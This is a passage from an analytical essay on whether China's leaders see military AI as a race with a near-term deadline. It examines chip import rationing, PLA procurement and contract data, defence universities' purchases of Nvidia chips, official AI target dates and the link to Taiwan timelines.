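Those approvals, along with the talk of a training bottleneck, suggest that Beijing is rationing American chips, letting in enough to help its main companies but too few to threaten Huawei. A government might do this if it saw AI as a long contest in which the supply of chips matters every year, but probably not if it expected the contest to end in 2027. Graylin cites projections made in the US Congress that China will be able to produce its own equivalent of the H200 in 2028, after such a contest would be over.

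If Washington enforces the November rule, Beijing will find it harder to keep refusing the H200s, because Chinese companies will lose much of the foreign computing power they have been able to use instead. Those companies will then need the H200s held in Hong Kong far more, and appear to lack only Beijing's approval to import them. If Beijing releases the chips in early 2027, it was probably counting on the foreign data centres and wants computing power soon. If it keeps them out even while China's best laboratories run short of computing power, its leaders must either strongly fear dependence on US chips or think they have plenty of time.

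## Whether spending and procurement match the words

An officer who praises AI in *PLA Daily* gives up nothing and may even benefit, since Xi has ordered the PLA to intelligentize. Buying AI is better evidence of belief because the money could have gone to missiles, fuel or pay. If China's leaders think AI will win battles, the PLA should be giving up other things to get it.

But purchases can also mislead readers about what a government believes. A government may fund military AI without expecting it to be decisive, either because it sees a small chance that it will be or because it is copying the United States. Low spending is just as ambiguous, because software costs far less than a destroyer. A government that firmly believed in AI might need only a modest budget for it, especially if civilian companies had already paid to develop the models.

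Who decides on a purchase also matters. Xi and the CMC presumably decide how many nuclear warheads China builds, but a contract for a few hundred thousand dollars more likely reflects what a unit or academy wants. Officers can also use such contracts to show loyalty to a slogan, just as they can by writing articles.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

The PLA publishes many of its smaller tenders so that civilian companies can bid. For the CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. They found the documents with keywords and a language model, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, intelligence, communications and cyber operations, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies.

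Some requests were for software to support commanders' decisions. One system would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others would search news, social media and business data for signs of unrest or political tension abroad. Many requests were for maritime systems, including software to recognize submarines from sonar data, which would help counter one of the U.S. military's main advantages.

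The PLA also wanted tools for deception and for defence against it. One request described a "fake sample library" of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, with software to swap faces and generate voices. Another was for four models to detect deepfakes. The PLA sought a cyber defence platform with "honeypots", decoy systems that attract intruders so that defenders can study them.

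Much of the list was more ordinary. One request for base security included over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of smart translation glasses. Other requests were for tools to find gambling apps or deleted data on phones, possibly those of the PLA's own personnel. An army could want these things without a theory of intelligentized warfare, and they fit the leadership's worries about loyalty and corruption at least as well.

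Most of the procurement requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is trying out many cheap prototypes and doesn't expect much from each one. They found no requests for major weapons. Some units wanted to use language models that DeepSeek and other companies had already trained. The PLA seems to be in a hurry to find useful tools. If it thought everything depended on having the most advanced model, it would have more reason to pay for training one, though it would probably do so in secret.

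The following month, the same three researchers made a stronger claim in *Foreign Affairs*: "Our analysis shows that the PLA is delivering" (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026). *China's AI Arsenal* drew on thousands of requests from the previous three years and included the unmanned systems that the CSET study had mostly left out. It described projects for drone swarms, robotic dogs, humanoid robots and small robots that could latch onto a satellite and disable it.

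The CSET study by the same researchers is more careful than their *Foreign Affairs* article. It says the PLA's requests for proposals do not reveal whether any proposal led to a working system that the PLA adopted. A request for a drone swarm, for example, shows only that somebody in the PLA wants one. The article also gives no contract values, so readers can't tell how much the PLA was willing to pay.

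*China's AI Arsenal* describes a military that experiments with the AI it can get now and expects small improvements to add up, which does not suggest a race to a threshold. Its authors worry that this approach will narrow the gap with the United States, but they expect technological advantages to be short-lived on both sides. Their view is closer to the claim that AI helps win battles than to the idea that it gives one side an irreversible lead.

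### How much the published contracts are worth

Award notices are stronger evidence than requests because the PLA publishes them after it has committed to a supplier, usually at a stated price. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000.

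The researchers looked more closely at the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts.

| Type of winner | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

The PLA is willing to buy AI from outside its traditional suppliers, although state companies still win the largest contracts. A Nanjing institute that belongs to CETC, the state electronics group, received $5.1 million to build a big-data system. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations were companies that reported no state ownership. One of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation.

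The published AI contracts averaged about $268 million a year, less than 0.1% of China's estimated defence spending in 2024. The Pentagon's latest annual report on the PLA, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), estimates that spending at between $304 billion and $377 billion.

The real figure is certainly higher. The notices exclude classified contracts, about a quarter of them give no price, and some from the first four months of 2023 are missing. They also leave out the salaries of the PLA's own researchers and most of the AI built into missiles and aircraft. McFaul and colleagues add that a company that does well in a public tender may get access to contracts the PLA never advertises. On the other hand, they defined AI broadly enough to include virtual-reality platforms, logistics systems and data collection.

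Nobody outside China knows how much the secret contracts would add. If the PLA spent ten times as much on AI as the notices show, AI would take up less than 1% of China's defence spending. At fifty times as much, AI would be a major programme costing about $13 billion a year, but still only roughly 4% of defence spending.

The PLA's AI contracting grew modestly between 2023 and 2024. It published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20%. (McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16%, which doesn't match their own counts.) The contracts' total value rose by 12.5%. China's announced defence budget grew by 5.2% after inflation in 2024, so spending on these contracts probably grew faster than the budget. But a few large contracts could have changed the result, and one year's growth doesn't establish a trend. *Harnessed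 Lightning* (2021), an earlier CSET study, examined nearly 350 AI equipment contracts from 2020, but it also covered purchases by state defence companies, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

### Military laboratories and Nvidia chips

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* reported that at least seven Chinese universities that support the armed forces or the defence industry had sought access to Nvidia's H200 chips. Two of them, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA. Both are on the US export blacklist and wanted to rent computing power rather than buy chips. The earliest request Bloomberg found was from June 2025, six months before Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China.

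Bloomberg could not establish whether any of the seven universities got access to the chips or what they would have used them for. It found no evidence that they had broken US export controls. The universities also do civilian research, so a request from one of them is not the same as a request from the PLA.

The quantities were small, in many cases a single server with eight chips. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said such a server could not train a leading model but was enough to adapt an open Chinese one for cyber operations or autonomous weapons. Nvidia called it "silly" to think that China's military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and said China had more than enough chips of its own for military purposes. But Nvidia has a reason to play down the risk because it wants to keep selling in China, and the universities evidently thought its chips were worth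 some effort to obtain.

WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records, studied more than 3,800 military procurement records from 2019 to 2025. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and military academies asked for specific chip models about 540 times. Nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 or the A800, a version made to comply with the first US export limits. Some of these requests may predate the controls. WireScreen concludes that the controls led to failed tenders and shortages but did not cut the PLA off from advanced American chips.

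C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes completed purchases of at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips in July 2025 and that Beihang bought a workstation with four in March 2026. The Harbin purchase may be among those C4ADS counted.

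This shows that researchers close to the PLA want American chips and sometimes get them, but it is much weaker evidence that China's leaders consider the chips a military priority. The purchases C4ADS found averaged about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November would be worth about $18 billion, more than thirty times the value of all published PLA contracts for AI in 2023 and 2024. If Xi thought the PLA urgently needed Nvidia's chips, he could have let more of them into the country and passed a few thousand to military laboratories, regardless of the terms of the American licences. He may have done so secretly, or the PLA may be satisfied with Huawei's chips. In either case, the universities' small orders would be a poor guide to the leadership's plans.

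### On parade, on trial and in use

At a large military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft, according to *China's AI Arsenal*. The choice of weapons shows what the leadership wanted Chinese and foreign audiences to notice. It reveals little about the software, because China could display a drone whether or not the drone could find a target by itself.

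Military trials of a weapon are more informative than displays of it. Norinco, a state arms company, built what it calls an Intelligent Precision Strike System and exhibited it at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. The PLA used the system in an exercise, according to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*. The system sent out drones, used their data to build a model of the battlefield, tracked targets, drew up strike plans and distributed firing information, while people gave the commands to fire.

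The PLA therefore has at least a working demonstration of the kind of system its theorists have described. But the claim that the system did almost everything by itself comes from a promotional video at Norinco's stand. Defense One does not report how often the system chose the right target or whether anyone tried to jam its drones. A person still gives the order to fire, which satisfies the PLA's teaching that commanders decide, even if the machine prepared everything the commander saw.

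Norinco showed nine other new combat systems at Zhuhai. One was an "AI-Enabled Synthetic Brigade", which combines armoured vehicles, drone swarms, loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and electronic warfare. Chinese analysts claimed that such brigades were ahead of American ones in digitizing the battlefield, but this has not been tested in combat between the two.

The Department of Defense was less impressed by the AI at the show, judging the advertised features to be either "aspirational" claims about the future or "modest" abilities for narrow tasks. For example, one exhibit was only a model of a two-seat fighter that would direct drones flying beside it. Unmanned systems that supposedly used AI generally needed people to program fixed targets beforehand, pilot them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

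Emphasizing Chinese strength helps the Pentagon justify its budget, so its modest assessment is more credible than an alarming one would have been. But the report, published in December 2025, mostly describes 2024. AI has improved a lot since then, and a drone that needed a preset target in 2024 may not need one now. The report also says that AI and unmanned systems were appearing more often in PLA exercises.

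| Stage | Example | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibition | Drones and robotic vehicles at the 2025 parade | A display does not show what the software can do |
| Trial | Norinco's strike-planning system in a PLA exercise | The company is the source for how autonomous it was |
| Real use | AI-generated propaganda and AI-assisted hacking | The known users are not clearly part of the PLA |

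The best examples of China using AI in practice are outside conventional combat. According to the Pentagon, state-affiliated Chinese hackers have used AI to study foreign networks and to help trick people into giving up information. Spamouflage, an online influence operation linked to China's police ministry, has spread AI-generated material abroad. In August 2024, its accounts promoted a deepfake video that appeared to show the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., with illegal drugs. These are easy places to start because they require only software, and a failed attempt has minor consequences compared with those that could follow a failed strike on a warship.

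In an October 2025 chapter for NBR, Meia Nouwens concludes that outsiders can't accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, because they lack systematic and reliable information. Nouwens, a specialist in Chinese defence at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, sees AI being used in unmanned systems but thinks AI-enabled command of a battle is still a long way off.

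Nobody has published the data needed to show that the PLA has overtaken the United States in military AI, or that intelligentization is all show. Nouwens suggests watching civilian companies instead. If they successfully adopt AI for complicated decisions, the PLA may be able to do something similar. This comparison would probably overstate the PLA's abilities, though, since a delivery company can train its software on millions of real deliveries, while the PLA has no recent war to learn from.

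### AI next to ships, missiles and warheads

Estimates of China's total military spending vary widely. CSIS's *China's Military in 10 Charts* cites one of $318 billion for 2024 and another of $471 billion. A report from the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that the PLA spent $158 billion on equipment alone that year, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The published AI contracts are small compared with any of these figures.

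| Chinese spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total defence, 2024 (Pentagon estimate) | $304–377 billion |
| Military equipment, 2024 (consultancy's estimate) | $158 billion |
| Third phase of the national chip fund, from May 2024 | $47.5 billion |
| Published PLA contracts for AI, 2023 and 2024 together | $0.54 billion |

McFaul and colleagues counted only Chinese procurement notices, so their total can't show whether the PLA spends more or less on AI than the American military does. The equipment estimate suggests that China can match the United States in overall equipment purchases, so if AI's share of them is small, a shortage of money is probably not the main reason.

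The chip fund is the largest sum in the table that has much to do with AI, at nearly 90 times the value of the published contracts. It supports the whole semiconductor industry, including makers of older chips for cars and household appliances, so only part of it counts as spending on AI. But leaders who see AI and computing as a foundation of national power would be likely to build up an industry that serves every customer, including the PLA.

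Most of the PLA's money visibly goes to traditional forms of military power, such as warships and nuclear weapons. Erickson (2024), in *Department of Defense Just Released 2024 China Military Power Report*, lists a navy of more than 370 ships. China also had more than 600 operational nuclear warheads by early 2024, and the Pentagon expected it to have over 1,000 by 2030, according to a second summary by Erickson (2024). In December 2024, China launched the first of a new type of amphibious assault ship.

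The rate at which China is building warships and missiles is consistent with most PLA writing on AI. Few PLA writers claim that AI will make these weapons obsolete within a few years, which would be hard to reconcile with building so many. Most expect AI to make existing weapons more effective, and drone swarms need something to carry them to the battle. The Pentagon thinks the new assault ship will probably carry drones. China also ordered many of its ships before large language models existed, and shipyards can't change their plans as quickly as software companies can.

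The low cost of software also limits what the comparison can show. The PLA can buy a thousand AI prototypes for less than the price of a large warship, so it has not had to choose between them. Spending would show how strongly the leaders believe in AI only if they visibly gave up something else for it, such as by cancelling a class of ships to pay for autonomous weapons or computing power.

China's nuclear arsenal provides a rough test of whether its leaders believe AI could give one country an irreversible lead, because a country with such a lead would have to neutralize its rivals' warheads. If China's leaders feared that the United States was about to gain that lead, they might build and hide more warheads as fast as possible. But the Pentagon's 2025 report said that China's warhead production had slowed. Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Philadelphia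 Inquirer (2025) that Beijing might feel less threatened by the United States than it did around 2021.

If Zhao is right, China's leaders became less afraid of the United States while American companies were making rapid progress in AI. That would be strange if they expected an American superintelligence to disarm them. But Zhao also suggested that China might be putting reform first after a corruption scandal in the PLA's missile force, in which case the slowdown would not be evidence of how its leaders see AI.

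## Whether Chinese sources attach a deadline to AI

Leaders who expected AI to settle the balance of power would probably plan around the date they expected that to happen. China has published many target dates for AI and for the PLA, but they mostly follow the Party's calendar of anniversaries and five-year plans, and none depends on a forecast of when AI will reach a certain level. Chinese officials usually treat AI as a long-term programme, though some military commentators describe an opportunity that will soon pass.

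### The official dates

| Year | Goal for the PLA | Goal for AI | What else falls then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Meet the "centenary goal" | Adoption of AI devices and agents above 70% | The PLA turns 100 |
| 2030 | "Decisive progress" towards the 2035 goal | World's primary AI innovation centre; adoption above 90% | The 15th Five-Year Plan ends |
| 2035 | Basically complete modernization | A fully "intelligent" economy and society | National target for basic modernization |
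| Mid-century | Become a world-class military | None in the national AI plans | The People's Republic turns 100 in 2049 |

In October 2017, Xi moved the target for basically modernizing the armed forces from mid-century to 2035. He kept mid-century as the target for a "world-class" military. *Overtaking on the Curve?* (Lee 2023) takes "world-class" to mean on a par with America's military. The Party added the 2027 goal in October 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, and has never fully explained what it requires. The sentence that announced the goal also told the PLA to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. AI is therefore part of the work due by 2027, but the Party did not say what level of AI the PLA had to reach.

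At the July 2026 study session, Xi wanted the PLA to meet its centenary goal "on schedule", according to Xinhua's Chinese readout. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) gives the year as 2027. Xi gave no date for the intelligent military system, which he wanted the PLA to build "gradually". Lee calls PLA modernization "methodical rather than revolutionary" and attributes its distant dates to how much the PLA still has to change in its organization and people.

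The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set goals for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan lists national defence among the uses of AI for 2025 and 2030, alongside civilian uses such as farming and medicine.

The plan also sets targets for the size of the core AI industry: 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. These imply growth of about 22% a year up to 2025 and about 20% a year afterwards. Planners who expected AI to take off in the late 2020s would have set targets that implied faster growth in those years. But the plan dates from 2017, and the planners may expect something different now.

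The State Council's plan called for major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025, but in April of that year Xi still named basic theory as a weakness. He told officials to work harder on it and did not suggest that China had missed its chance.

The AI Plus targets come from the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The 70% and 90% figures measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is, so China might reach both with the models it already has. Local governments copy the dates into their own plans. Chongqing's *15th Five-Year AI Development Plan* (2026), issued on 31 July, repeats the 90% target for 2030 and adds a local target of an "intelligent economy" core industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. Chongqing's officials may well treat 2030 as a real deadline for selling and using AI products.

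CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, presented the schedule as patient. It described the five-year plan as part of a 15-year effort toward a once-in-a-century achievement, and said each of these periods is longer than many governments can plan for.

The Chinese sources give no date for AGI. Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), notes that the five-year plan has one line on AGI and the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention it. She concludes that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term goal, not pressing enough for a one-year plan. By contrast, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in January 2026 that something equivalent to AGI would arrive within 12 to 24 months.

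### The plenum of October 2026

The Party's Central Committee usually holds a full meeting, or plenum, once a year. A plenum can change the schedule, as the 2020 one did when it announced the PLA's 2027 goal. The latest plenum met in Beijing from 26 to 29 October 2026.

The Fifth Plenum did not change the dates for AI. According to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), its main business was a resolution on how the Party governs itself. The communiqué does not mention AI, and it mentions modernizing the armed forces only in a list of the Politburo's work over the past year. The resolution is a separate document, but the Party would be unlikely to reschedule its AI programme in a text about Party discipline.

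The plenum also scheduled the next Party Congress for the second half of 2027, according to the full Chinese communiqué. Congress reports often contain long-term goals, so the Congress is the next obvious occasion to set new target dates. It also gives generals and ministers a reason to show results in 2027, whatever happens in AI.

The plenum also confirmed the Party's expulsion of 16 people whom the CMC had investigated. They include Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli and Li Qiaoming, the general who had recommended big data for clearing the fog of war. If Xi had already decided to fight in 2027, removing so many commanders this late would be a large risk. He may think disloyal commanders are the greater risk, but the purge fits a goal of readiness better than a fixed date for war.

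### Phrases that sound like a countdown

Several set phrases in Chinese writing on AI suggest that time is short. Most of them predate the current interest in AI, and officials apply them to many other subjects.

In 2002, Jiang Zemin, then the Party's leader, called the first two decades of the century a **"period of strategic opportunity"**, in which he expected conditions abroad to let China concentrate on growth. In 2022, Xi changed the description to a period that combines opportunity with risk. The current five-year plan keeps his version, which EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, renders as "strategic opportunities exist alongside risks and challenges". The passage concerns China's whole development and mentions a technological revolution as one helpful trend, along with a shift in the international balance of power.

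The 2017 AI plan applies similar language directly to AI, calling it a "major strategic opportunity" that China must seize to build a first-mover advantage. The State Council also noted that developed countries were trying to do the same. Its officials evidently thought starting early would help, but the plan spreads the work over 13 years.

Chinese official documents use "seize the initiative" and similar phrases about the economy and fighting corruption as well as AI, so this language is poor evidence of when anyone expects AI to matter. In 2017, the State Council wanted China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in AI. The five-year plan uses "strategic initiative" for the economy as a whole, which should win it through high-quality development. The October communiqué uses a similar phrase in its passage on Party discipline, where the Party and the people have "seized the historic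 initiative".

**"Overtaking on the curve"** expresses the PLA's hope of passing the United States during a change in technology. The phrase implies a time limit, because a curve in the road ends, but Zhang Xicheng gave no date when he warned in November 2026 that the chance was closing. He was also writing about several fields, including intelligent sensing and quantum information, and Chinese officials and carmakers have used the phrase about electric cars for years.

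The five-year plan similarly puts "embodied" AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, on the same level as quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and nuclear fusion, as Paul Triolo points out in the DigiChina forum. Few people expect fusion to change the balance of power by 2030. The plan's urgent tone therefore reflects a general worry about falling behind in technology at least as much as a particular expectation about AI.

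Chinese sources less often describe AI as a looming danger. According to Lee, the 2019 defence white paper warned that the PLA's technological gap could widen and that an adversary might surprise it with new technology. This is the closest an official military text comes to expressing fear that another country could suddenly pull ahead, but the warning has no date and is not limited to AI.

The same white paper described intelligentized war as *chuxian duanni*, or showing its first signs. *Military Rules Before Algorithms* used the same words in *PLA Daily* in October 2026, although AI had improved enormously in the seven years between. The writer may have copied an approved phrase, but anyone who thought the decisive moment was close had good reason to choose a stronger one. Zhang did so a few weeks later, when he wrote that recent conflicts had already begun to reveal the power of intelligentization.

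American summaries can make the Chinese texts sound more urgent than they are. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) report that military theorists saw a rare opportunity to leap past their adversaries, and that one expected Star Wars to "become a reality". They caution that these writings are not authoritative and that the PLA had not yet adopted a formal plan for intelligentization. Yet they conclude that "China believes it is racing toward AI-enabled future military dominance", which presents the hopes of some theorists as the belief of the whole country.

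### AI and the timing of force against Taiwan

Beijing might attack Taiwan sooner if it expected an American AI breakthrough to put victory out of reach, or wait if it expected its own AI to make victory easier. A report that China has "an AI deadline for Taiwan" therefore needs to specify whose AI is involved and whether China would want to act before the deadline or after it.

China's formal conditions for using force against Taiwan do not mention technology. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows force if Taiwan secedes, if a major event occurs that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are completely exhausted. The last condition is vague enough to cover almost any reason. Xi said in 2019 that the dispute should not pass from generation to generation. He treats unification as part of the national rejuvenation that the Party wants by mid-century, but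 he has not publicly set a year for unification.

Some recent texts that might have linked AI to Taiwan do not. The July 2026 readout covers unmanned technology and combat readiness without mentioning Taiwan. The October communiqué mentions work on Taiwan only briefly and does not mention AI. Zhang Xicheng's article, the most urgent of the recent *PLA Daily* pieces on AI, does not discuss Taiwan. The five-year plan covers computing power and algorithms, the PLA, and unification in separate parts, although a government is unlikely to announce the timing of a war in an economic plan.

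The connection between 2027 and Taiwan comes mainly from American officials. In March 2021, Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate that the threat to Taiwan could become real within six years. In February 2023, William Burns, the CIA director, said Xi had instructed the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully, but added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. The Pentagon said in its 2025 report on the PLA that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. These statements may rest on good secret intelligence. They concern what the PLA should be able to do by a certain date, though outsiders have sometimes treated them as predictions of when it will act.

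Xi has rejected that interpretation. According to an American official who briefed reporters, he told Biden in November 2023 that China had no plans for military action in 2027 or 2035. He would probably have said this even if he were planning a surprise attack.

Lee comes closest to connecting AI with Taiwan, but his argument rests on military need rather than timing. American intervention is the main obstacle to a successful attack on the island, so the PLA has to prepare to fight the United States and find ways around American strengths. AI looks essential for finding them. This sensible argument explains why the PLA would want AI at any date. Lee does not suggest that Beijing is waiting for a particular system or would hurry to act before America built one.

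Some Western analysts argue that China might attack Taiwan if it feared losing the AI race, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there. This is an inference about what China's leaders would do if they believed an AI lead could be permanent, and there is little evidence that they believe this. An attack would also hurt China, because its companies train their best models largely on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and TSMC makes those chips too. American laboratories would still have the chips they had already installed.

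The PLA's 2027 centenary goal dates from 2020, when few people in any government were planning for AGI, and the year was chosen because it is the PLA's hundredth anniversary. The goal is easy to confuse with an AI deadline because 2027 also includes the Party Congress, the AI Plus target of 70%, and most of the period in which Amodei expected something like AGI. The overlap could still be dangerous, even if nobody in Beijing planned it, because a sudden leap in American AI that year would come just as Xi expected his generals to be ready.

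### How much silence can show

China would keep any decision to tie an attack on Taiwan to an AI milestone highly secret, so the absence of such a decision from newspapers is only weak evidence that none exists. But if many officers believed AI would soon create or end an opportunity to take Taiwan, some of them would probably write about it in general terms.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on who holds the belief and how thoroughly an analyst looks for it. Suppose the analyst initially sees a 20% chance that the belief exists, and suppose nobody would write about the link unless the belief existed.

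| Who would hold the belief | What the analyst reads | Chance of finding a trace, if the belief exists | Chance that it exists, after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many officers and officials | Thousands of articles | 60% | 9% |
| Many officers and officials | A few prominent texts | 10% | 18% |
| Xi and a few advisers | Thousands of articles | 5% | 19% |

If a long search of Chinese sources found no link between AI and a deadline, that would be fairly good evidence that the belief is not widely held, but almost no evidence about what Xi privately believes. The absence of a link in three or four prominent texts hardly changes the likelihood of either, so it cannot establish that no Chinese author has made one.

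There is some reason to expect a common belief to leave traces in print, since *PLA Daily* published Rong and Hu's speculation about an AGI surprise strike, a sensitive subject. But Lim found no article in the newspaper about frightened officers corrupting the data for military AI. Authors who avoid that subject would be even more careful about the timing of a war. The 2025 restrictions on what people may post about the military give them another reason for caution.

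A keyword search like Lim's could help settle the matter if it looked for AI milestones and Taiwan together. The search terms would have to include euphemisms, because PLA authors often call the United States the "strong enemy" and the Taiwan Strait the "main strategic direction". A search for "Taiwan" alone would miss many of the articles most likely to connect the two.
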